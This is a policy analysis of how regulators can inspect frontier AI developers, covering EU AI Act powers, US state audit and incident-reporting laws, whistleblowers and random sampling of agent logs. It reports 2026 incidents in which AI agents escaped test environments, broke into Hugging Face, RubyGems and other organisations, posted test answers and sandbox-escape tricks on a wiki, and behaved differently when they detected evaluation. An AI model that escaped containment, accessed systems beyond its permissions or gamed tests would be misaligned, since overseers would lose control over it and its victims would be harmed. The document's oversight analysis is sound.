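Article 2 of the Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Most frontier developers already have models on sale, so the Commission can ask them in writing about their risk management. But the exclusion gives them an argument for refusing to discuss unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

### Remedies and fines

*Article 93* in the European Commission's edition lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with the basic documentation duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Documents alone, however alarming, cannot support such a request, so the AI Office needs the capacity to evaluate models as well as review documents. If a provider offers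 commitments during talks with officials, the Commission can make them binding.

In urgent cases the Commission can impose interim measures, including a ban on making a model available, before it opens formal proceedings. Under the 2026 regulation, it can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and it finds, at first sight, that the provider has broken the Act. The regulation does not mention stopping a training run.

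The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. If the AI Office detected one in ten violations and always imposed the maximum, the average penalty would be €60 million per violation. A company might gain more than that by releasing an important model a few weeks early, though it would also risk losing the European market if the Commission ordered it to withdraw the model.

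Refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", according to the lawyer Elisabetta Righini, quoted in The Next Web. The maximum fine is the same as for breaching the safety rules, so a company cannot lower its maximum fine by keeping evaluators out. It might still prefer to be fined for refusing if an evaluation would reveal something that led to a recall.

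Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply. It normally has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. An investigation as long as the eight-year one into Ranbaxy could fit within the limit.

### The first four months of enforcement

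The AI Office was already short of people when its powers took effect. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible had 36 staff. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In METR's pilot at Anthropic, one person spent three weeks testing part of one system. A unit of 36 could in principle repeat that exercise at every frontier developer several times a year, but it would need people with the right skills, and it also has to read every provider's documents.

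On 24 August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*) and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, calls the earlier approach "very cooperative" and says the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

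This round of requests was close to a routine check. It came just after several well-publicised hacking incidents, but the Commission wrote to far more companies than had been involved in them, so a company that received the questions could not infer that officials suspected it of anything.

The Commission then sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the summer's incidents, in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

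The companies' replies evidently left some questions open. The Commission made a further request in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The scientific panel had discussed that problem at a special meeting on 9 October, according to the European Commission.

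By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources as cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. In the most prominent cases so far, then, officials had spent about two months exchanging questions and answers without using their power to examine the models.

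That may be sensible, since a model evaluation cannot show how many incidents a company had. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

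The compulsory powers may already be useful as a threat. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it. Since August, the Commission has been able to set a deadline for such access and fine a provider that misses it. When Anthropic agreed, those powers were only weeks away but not yet in force, so it is hard to tell how much they influenced the decision.

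### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents, because both happened during tests. The Act excludes testing before release, and on a strict reading the Commission could act over an escape from a commercial product but not over the same escape from a company's laboratory a month before release.

Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the incidents could show that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research. This reading has some appeal because the Act requires a provider to manage the systemic risks of its models, and a company that cannot contain a model during testing may not understand the risks of selling it. However, a duty to assess the risks of a marketed model does not obviously require the provider to run a secure laboratory.

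The outcome could also depend on the facts of each case. Stan names OpenAI's flagship, Sol, as one of the two models that broke out. If Sol was already on sale, OpenAI could not easily argue that its tests came before Sol reached the market, although it could still argue this for the other model. The exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission might cite that phrase against a company whose agent reached the internet, but it seems to mean deliberate trials outside the laboratory, not escapes.

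If the companies' view prevails, the EU's strongest powers will apply mainly after release. An amendment could extend the Act to certain internal uses, for example by covering any model above a computing threshold once a company lets it run with access to the company's own systems. Companies would object that officials should not supervise basic research. Basing the rule on which systems a model can access, rather than on what researchers are studying, would partly answer that objection.

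### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law applies this term to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. California therefore gets information about unreleased models that the EU Act does not clearly provide, but it relies on summaries the companies write themselves.

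SB 53 does not require audits. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk, and can issue subpoenas under general powers. To use these powers well, the office would first need some reason to suspect that a developer had ignored its framework or that a summary was false. Apart from incident reports and whistleblowers, the law creates few ways for the office to learn of such violations.

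A single $1 million penalty is too small to deter a violation that saves a company much more, though penalties for several violations could add up and a court case would bring bad publicity.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, follows a similar model. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but does not currently require third-party audits. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, which has long experience of examining banks. That experience could be useful if New York gave the office similar powers over AI developers.

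### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual third-party audits from 2028, a step California and New York did not take. The audits take place even without a complaint, an incident or a suspicious figure in a report. Because private auditors do the work, the state does not need enough technical staff to examine every developer itself.

But a yearly audit is predictable, so its effectiveness depends heavily on whether the auditor examines past records. Suppose a developer switches off part of its monitoring for two months of the year. If those months fall at random and the auditor tests only the controls running on the day of the audit, the chance of catching the violation is about one in six. If the developer knows the date, it can switch the monitoring back on beforehand, and the chance falls to zero. An auditor who examines complete logs for the whole year could catch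 the violation whenever it happened, but only if the developer keeps the logs and cannot alter them.

The audits will also need clear standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. An auditor can establish fairly objectively whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but competent auditors may disagree about whether those tests were good enough. A developer that can choose its own auditor could therefore pick the most lenient one. The Gujarat experiment suggests that independent assignment, central payment and back-checks can reduce this problem.

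Private audits also cannot replace a decision by the state. Gujarat's officials often did nothing when inspectors found pollution, and an auditor's report on an AI developer would have little effect if the authorities also did nothing. The EU has an authority that can act on bad findings, but it has no fixed schedule for producing them and could learn from Illinois's annual audits. Illinois could in turn learn from the EU's authority, since audit findings need an authority willing to act on them.

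### California's proposals for verifiers and resident auditors

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers that obtained it would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries or damage. This protection would have given developers a reason to invite scrutiny, but it could also have led them to seek out the most lenient certifier. To prevent that, the state would have had to supervise the certifiers closely, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

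AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. A register lets the state exclude dishonest auditors, though it cannot ensure that audits are thorough. The threat of exclusion works best on auditors with many clients, because one that depends on a single large developer may fear losing that client more than losing its registration.

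The Assure Act, a California bill introduced in December 2026, is much more ambitious. It would place third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. In an emergency, state officials could also stop a company from training a model, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report.

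Together these two powers address a weakness of the other laws. An official who can halt training needs to learn of a problem before the training ends. An auditor working inside the company might find it in time, but an annual audit or an exchange of letters probably would not. The closest precedent is the resident inspector at an American nuclear plant, who works for the government. A private auditor who stays for years could come to depend on the company or see things as its staff do, so California would need to rotate auditors and control who hires them.

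The California bill might also face a Fourth Amendment challenge if the auditors report to the state and a court treats them as state agents. A fixed plan for auditing every major developer would help California defend the law.

### Federal powers, Britain and China

The US government has no general power like the EU's to inspect frontier developers. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file reports for a study even without a specific law enforcement purpose. In 2024 it used this power to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about AI investments and partnerships. The agency could ask about safety practices too, but its remit is competition and consumer protection.

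Congress has considered several ways to go further. One measure would have the same agency enforce disclosure duties on certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). A more far-reaching Senate draft would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A similar law could end Illinois's audit duty before the first audit took place. A federal power to block models would be difficult to use without an equally strong power to examine them, so losing the state audits could leave officials with less evidence for deciding which models to block.

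Britain has relied on cooperation. The institute that Anthropic turned away in September 2026 tests models by agreement with their developers, so it could not require access. A voluntary tester can still gain the trust of a company's engineers and see a good deal.

China's rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, look more like ordinary inspection law. When the authorities inspect a service, its provider must explain the sources, scale, types and labelling of its training data and how its algorithms work, and must give the inspectors technical help. The rules do not require suspicion for this. However, they focus heavily on prohibited content and exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so, like the EU Act, they largely do not cover internal models.

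The main regimes differ most clearly in what starts an examination and who carries it out:

| Regime | Trigger | Examiner | Notice to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU request for information | A need to assess compliance, with no suspicion required | AI Office, using the company's answers | A written request with a deadline |
| EU model evaluation | Insufficient information, or an inquiry into systemic risk | AI Office or experts it appoints | A written request with reasons and a deadline |
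| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No compulsory audit | None required | Does not apply |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | The calendar, once a year | Third-party auditor | Foreseeable |
| California Assure Act, proposed | None needed, since auditors are already inside | Third-party auditors | Continuous presence |

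## How a regulator can come to suspect an AI developer

Officials with the power to examine an AI model still have to decide which developer to examine and what to ask about. They may learn of a possible violation from the developer, its staff, or outsiders such as customers, security researchers and victims. In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic caused several incidents outside those companies, and outsiders often noticed them first.

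### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* recounts that Hugging Face announced an AI-powered breach on 16 July. By its own account, OpenAI first detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after that announcement. It linked the activity to Hugging Face and told the company on 20 July, and went public the next day.

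Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from "a company blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). OpenAI also reported the breach to the AI Office but, if Benifei is right, only after the public announcement.

The second incident took much longer to explain. On 12 May, a member of the security team at RubyGems, a library of software packages for programmers, announced a "major malicious attack". Four months later, three outside researchers attributed it to OpenAI's agents (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*). They said the agents had flooded the site with 2,000 packages and tried to steal access keys. OpenAI replied that the agents' tasks were benign (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*) and that it could not confirm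 any attempt to exploit security flaws.

In May and June, OpenAI's agents also took over DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German-language site for programmers. In about 17,000 posts, they swapped answers to test questions and tricks for escaping their test environment. A moderator began deleting the posts in June. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that someone on OpenAI's network first browsed the site on 21 June, and that the posts stopped the next day. The public learned of the takeover in September.

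In the fourth case, a recent Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | Who made it public | When a regulator learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | May | Unclear | RubyGems on 12 May; researchers named OpenAI on 11 September | AI Office aware by 18 September, without a formal report |
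| DseWiki | 24 May to 22 June | Probably by 21 June | Reuters and researchers on 4 September; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | By 7 September |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 19 to 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | OpenAI reported it, apparently after going public |
| Anthropic's unauthorised access | Summer | Before mid-October | Euronews described it on 14 October | Before 14 October, when the AI Office had already reviewed Anthropic's documents |

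Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. When journalists asked about it on 7 September, a Commission spokesman said "we have indeed received an incident report" (Deccan Chronicle, *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*, 2026). But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* later stated that OpenAI had not reported it. The spokesman may have meant the report on Hugging Face, or the two sides may disagree about what counts as a formal report. The Commission also declined to say when the report arrived (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether it was late.

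### What developers must report

Each AI law defines which incidents a developer must report and how quickly:

| Law | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
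| California SB 53 | Theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Almost the same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

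The state definitions are very narrow. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. None of the four incidents is known to have injured anyone. The Hugging Face breach might still qualify as deception, since the agents coordinated in secret and got around their containment. But OpenAI could reply that the agents did this in a hacking test, and the definition excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour.

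The EU's definition is wider but vague. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds it hard to fit the wiki into the definition, because nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. In 2025, OpenAI signed the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Under the code, developers should consider "near misses" when they reassess their risks. Developers do not have to report near misses to the AI Office, though such reports could warn officials before anyone is hurt.

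The developer decides whether an event meets the definition, so it can easily avoid reporting one. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, in which models behave in ways their developers did not intend, as a research question to write up in system cards. It handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it within days, but treated the wiki episode as research. On 16 September it announced a new framework for faster reporting and revealed further cases.

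Companies rarely have a reason to invent incidents, so the incidents they report usually did happen, but their reports may well understate the extent. Ten days after first announcing the July breach, OpenAI had found that it affected more outside organisations than initially reported (ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, 2026). Short deadlines make understatement more likely, which is a reason to require a quick first report and a fuller one later.

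Where a regulator needs grounds for suspicion before it can inspect, a company's incident report would usually provide them, at least for an inspection of that incident. The code of practice states that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That protects the company's legal position, but officials may still treat the report as grounds for suspicion.

### Why a company would report itself

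A company that admits a violation gives up its chance of escaping detection, so it needs the prospect of a lower fine in return. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed how to set that fine. Suppose a violator faces a 20% chance of detection and a $50 million fine, which makes its expected fine $10 million. If violators that report themselves are charged only $9.9 million, reporting is slightly cheaper than keeping quiet. Violating the rule still costs about $10 million, so the discount hardly weakens deterrence.

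If five of 20 developers have broken the rule, a regulator that inspects four at random finds one violator on average. With the discount, all five report themselves, and the regulator can keep the same detection probability by inspecting three of the other 15.

A report may also bring inspectors. If hosting them costs the company $2 million in staff time and disruption, reporting costs $11.9 million in total, while keeping quiet costs 20% of $52 million, or $10.4 million. To make reporting worthwhile again, the law would have to reduce the penalty for self-reporters to below $8.4 million.

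When fines are low, no discount on the fine is large enough to make reporting cheaper than keeping quiet. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. With a 20% chance of detection and the same $2 million inspection cost, keeping quiet costs $600,000 on average, while reporting costs $2 million even if the state waives the fine. A separate penalty for failing to report would help, but only if it was large or the state was likely to find out.

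Kaplow and Shavell also assume that violators know what they have done. A developer may have to search millions of log entries to find out whether its agents broke into something. If the search costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of uncovering a violation, searching and then reporting costs about $4 million on average at the original discount. Not searching costs 30% of $10 million, or $3 million. The developer is better off searching only if the reduced penalty is below about $6.7 million. A discount that large would also tempt developers to violate the rule deliberately and then confess.

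The law can avoid this conflict by treating accidents differently from deliberate violations. Under a 1995 policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine when a company finds a violation through a systematic audit and reports it promptly. It generally cuts that part by 75% if the company found the violation some other way. A legislature could also require AI developers to search their logs, so that ignorance would no longer be an excuse.

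Reporting does not always attract more inspections. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that American environmental regulators inspected companies less after the companies reported their own violations, and that the companies' compliance improved. Perhaps well-run companies were more likely to report in the first place, but regulators evidently can reward candour.

*OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September 2026 in response to OpenAI's own report on the breach. He sent the company 16 questions and demanded internal documents. Another developer might conclude that it should publish less, though keeping quiet about the wiki did not protect OpenAI for long.

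### Reports on internal use

California already requires the largest developers to submit summaries of the risk from using their models internally, and Illinois will require such summaries every three months by default. Illinois asks for a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that had neglected its assessments might have little to report.

A summary alone is unlikely to provide grounds for an inspection. A developer that admits an internal model is dangerous has revealed a risk, but not necessarily a violation. A summary is mainly useful for putting the developer's claims on record. If officials ask for specific facts, such as how many agents ran without human supervision in March, they can later check the answers against logs or a witness's account. Vague claims, such as having "robust internal controls", are much harder to prove false.

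### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that no outside test would, such as a skipped safety review or a switched-off monitor. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined who uncovered fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%), which regulates financial markets. The study covers only exposed frauds, so it cannot show how often employees knew about fraud and said nothing.

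Employees often had good reason to say nothing. In 82% of the cases with a named whistleblower, the employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities. Money seemed to encourage them to come forward. In healthcare, whistleblowers can claim a share of what the government recovers, as Dinesh Thakur did in the Ranbaxy case. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14% of those in industries without such rewards. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap is large.

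The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties in cases above $1 million. In fiscal 2023 it received more than 18,000 tips and gave awards to 68 people. Tips that earned no award may still have been true, since cases take years and a true tip may not lead to a large penalty. A regulator that receives so many tips needs staff to sort them before it can act on them.

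AI laws protect whistleblowers but mostly don't pay them. Illinois forbids developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also requires the largest developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and to send monthly updates to employees who use it. California has similar rules. Covered employees are those whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the protection may not extend to an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices that logs are missing.

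Under these laws, even a 30% reward on a $1 million fine would be only $300,000, which may not persuade an employee whose shares are worth millions. To make rewards work, a legislature would have to raise the fines or fund the rewards from another source.

The EU's AI Office opened a secure reporting tool in November 2025 that lets insiders send information anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. But many of the relevant staff work in San Francisco, and the law would probably be of little help to someone dismissed there for reporting a violation.

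Companies can also discourage people from speaking. In 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report.

An employee who provides a date, a document and the name of a system can meet almost any threshold for an inspection. A general warning is less likely to. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said publicly that it and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. The statement drew attention in Congress, but a court would be unlikely to accept it as grounds to inspect any particular system. Officials could use it as a reason to interview Coxon, who might know something more specific.

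### Complaints and outside tests

According to 高, the EU has created a complaint tool for the public and a separate channel for downstream providers, companies that build products on somebody else's model. Users mostly see what a model says and does in ordinary use. They can report a safeguard that has stopped working, but they may mistake an ordinary error for a violation. Downstream providers know more because developers must give them technical documentation. Their complaints should also be more credible because they must explain their reasons and the relevant facts. A developer can't easily stop users from complaining, but a small downstream provider that depends on one developer's model may be afraid to complain.

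Outside testers can try to reproduce the results that developers publish. Cornelißen reports that by September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. A failure to reproduce a result can mislead if the sample is small. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of one experiment. If an outsider repeated the experiment 100 times and saw four attempts, the observed rate would be almost three times Anthropic's, but four or more attempts would occur about 6% of the time even if Anthropic's figure were right. With 1,000 runs, 40 or more attempts would occur less than one time in a million if the figure were right.

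A regulator should also consider how many groups are testing. If 20 groups each ran the experiment 100 times, about one would probably see four or more attempts and might accuse Anthropic of understating the danger. Differences between the test setups could also make a group's results differ from Anthropic's. A large, well-documented discrepancy can still justify an inspection, especially if the tester hands over the full transcripts. But clean test results cannot rule out a problem, because a model may behave better when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did.

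### Victims and independent records

Victims hold records that the developer doesn't control. Euractiv's *Quand les agents d'OpenAI prennent le contrôle de votre site web* reports that when OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, it felt to the site's owner like an old-fashioned attack by internet trolls. The moderator deleted pages, but researchers later rebuilt them from the site's edit history, so OpenAI could not have hidden the episode by erasing its own logs.

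Victims usually don't know who attacked them. At RubyGems, many of the suspicious packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address, but anyone could have added that to frame OpenAI. Willison found it more convincing that the packages used similar tricks to retrieve the same kinds of files as the wiki agents, which OpenAI had already confirmed were its own. Knowing who was behind one incident can therefore help investigators identify who was behind another.

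This kind of attribution could reasonably support an inspection, because several separate clues point to the same company, but it can take months. RubyGems announced on 12 May that it had been attacked. If officials had linked the attack to OpenAI within a few weeks, they could have begun asking questions before the agents reached Hugging Face in July.

Investigations that start from a known victim also tend to stay close to that incident. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the Hugging Face breach and covered events from 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded the attack on RubyGems and the posts on DseWiki, which had stopped on 22 June.

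Cloud providers could have identified the agents faster. About 98.5% of the wiki edits came from publicly visible addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft could presumably have looked up the customer. A cloud provider also knows how much computing power each customer uses. A developer that rents 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, passes California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. If it claimed to have trained nothing that large, it would have to explain what it had used the chips for.

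Such records could help AI regulators in the way employers' wage reports helped Danish tax collectors. They show the scale and timing of activity but not its purpose, and a company might have used the rented chips to serve customers or train several smaller models. A regulator that finds a company rented enough computing power to reach a legal threshold therefore has more reason to ask how it was used than to accuse the company of a violation.

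These records also may not be independent of the developer. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, so a cloud provider may not want to report a developer it has invested in. A developer that builds its own data centres has no cloud provider to report it, although it still has suppliers of chips and electricity.

### Contradictions and combinations of weak signals

A developer's documents can also contradict one another. The developer may promise in its safety framework that a person reviews every agent with access to company systems, then describe in a later system card agents that ran unsupervised over a weekend. Officials can find such conflicts without a leak or a search, and can cite them openly because there is no informant to protect.

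When statements in two of a company's documents conflict, the cause may just be careless drafting or a policy that changed between the two dates. But if the company can't explain the conflict, at least one statement is wrong, which is often enough for a regulator to demand the underlying records. Companies may respond by writing vaguer documents, so comparing documents works best when the law requires companies to disclose specific facts.

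Several weak signals together can meet a threshold that none meets alone. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a developer is breaking a rule. A certain kind of customer complaint is three times as common at violators as at compliant companies, and a certain mismatch in cloud records is four times as common. The complaint alone would raise the probability to about 14%, and the mismatch alone to about 17%. If the two are independent, together they raise it to about 39%, which passes the 25% threshold in the earlier examples.

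That calculation works only if the signals are independent. If a hundred customers complain after reading the same newspaper article, their complaints amount to one signal. A regulator should record where each piece of information came from, to avoid counting it twice and to defend the inspection in court.

### When silence is a signal

A developer's failure to report a known event can also be evidence, but it is suspicious only if the law clearly required a report. The AI Office knew about the attack on RubyGems by mid-September but had received no formal incident report. Willison thought that OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own logs or knew about it and chose not to tell RubyGems. The first would suggest poor monitoring and the second concealment, so either could justify an inspection. But OpenAI described its agents' tasks as harmless, so it may have decided that the law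 didn't require a report.

Officials can also check whether a developer reports fewer incidents than expected. Suppose that honest developers of a certain size average four reportable incidents a year, occurring independently, and that one developer in ten never reports anything because it hides incidents or doesn't look for them. An honest developer would have a year without incidents less than 2% of the time. If a developer reports nothing all year, the chance that it is hiding incidents or not looking for them rises from 10% to 86%.

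If honest developers average only one reportable incident every two years, they will have nothing to report in 61% of years. A year without reports then raises the probability that a developer is dishonest only from 10% to about 15%. The American state laws define reportable incidents so narrowly that they probably put regulators in this position. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Requiring reports of near misses would provide more information and make a year without reports stronger evidence of dishonesty.

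But if the penalty for not reporting is too harsh, companies will report everything. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) describes this problem among banks that must report suspected money laundering. When the fine for missing a case is very high, banks file reports on harmless transactions, and investigators struggle to find the important ones. A frontier developer could hide its report of a serious escape among thousands of reports of trivial agent errors, and the high number of reports would make it look candid.

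A developer's silence about its test results can also make a regulator suspicious. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why a company might voluntarily reveal even mediocre results. If everyone knows that each company has a result and can prove it at no cost, the company with the best result will publish it. Customers will then assume the others did worse, so the second-best has a reason to publish too, and so on until only the worst stays silent.

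If a developer publishes no result from a test of whether its model could help build a biological weapon, outsiders cannot tell whether it hid an alarming score or never ran the test. If the law requires the test and a dated record of it, a developer that publishes nothing either has broken the law or has a result that officials can demand to see. Officials should ask for the result privately before treating the developer's silence as a sign of guilt, since it may have withheld the result for security reasons.

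## Combining routine and triggered inspection when there are few developers

A regulator must inspect without grounds for suspicion to find violations that show no outward sign. But choosing firms at random, as tax offices choose taxpayers, achieves little in frontier AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten, few enough for a regulator to visit every one each year. Choosing among them at random would mainly mean leaving some uninspected. Random selection is more useful for choosing which records to inspect within each developer, because no inspector can read them all.

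### Sampling inside a developer

Inspectors can draw at random from anything a developer keeps a list of:

| What inspectors draw | What they can check |
|---|---|
| Dates | Which agents were running on an ordinary day, and whether monitors covered them |
| Training runs | Whether the run matched the declared plan |
| Safety test records | Whether staff ran the whole test and kept the bad results |
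| Changes to safeguards | Who approved the change, and why |
| Access logs | Which people and agents opened the model weights |
| Employees | Whether people follow the written procedure |

Choosing interviewees at random also protects informants. If inspectors interview 20 randomly chosen employees along with the engineer who wrote to them, the company will find it hard to tell who the informant was.

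Suppose an inspector draws 300 agent sessions at random from a year's list of ten million and finds that all of them had the required supervision. If 1% of all sessions had lacked it, the chance of drawing 300 supervised ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The inspector can conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%. For any sample with no violations, dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately this upper limit, so 3,000 sessions with no violations would put the rate below about 0.1%. The length of the list hardly matters, provided it is much longer than the sample.

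This result still allows for as many as 100,000 unsupervised sessions, which is one per cent of ten million. If only one session in the year broke the rules, inspectors would have a 0.003% chance of drawing it, however disastrous it was. The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they see. If they miss half, 300 clean records would show only that the rate is below about 2%.

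A company-wide sample can also miss a small but dangerous area. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI reported monitoring gaps of less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic, yet its monitors did not run on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. If such tests made up one session in a thousand, a company-wide sample of 300 sessions would have only a 26% chance of including any. Inspectors should draw a separate sample from each high-risk group, such as hacking tests and agents that can reach model weights.

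Reading records of ordinary work also helps inspectors assess models that behave differently when tested. Charnock and colleagues report that during one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to more than 20%. Logs from last month show what a model did in its normal work, before anyone knew which sessions an inspector would choose. Inspectors can also test versions saved partway through training, which sometimes show worrying behaviour that is no longer visible in the finished model. A model that suspected inspectors might read any of its sessions could still fool them, but only by behaving well all the time.

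Drawing dates works best against violations that last. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, calculated how many surprise visits a uranium enrichment plant would need. In their example, an operator needs 19 days to produce a significant quantity of undeclared uranium and can choose them from the 351 days of the year without a scheduled inspection. The chance that at least one of r random visits falls on one of those days is

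1 − (1 − 19/351)ʳ.

Thirteen visits give a just over 50% chance of catching the violation, and reaching 95% would take 54 visits. If the violation lasted 60 days, 13 visits would have a 91% chance of catching it, but if it lasted a single day, the chance would be less than 4%. Inspectors need reliable records to catch brief violations.

### Protecting the list

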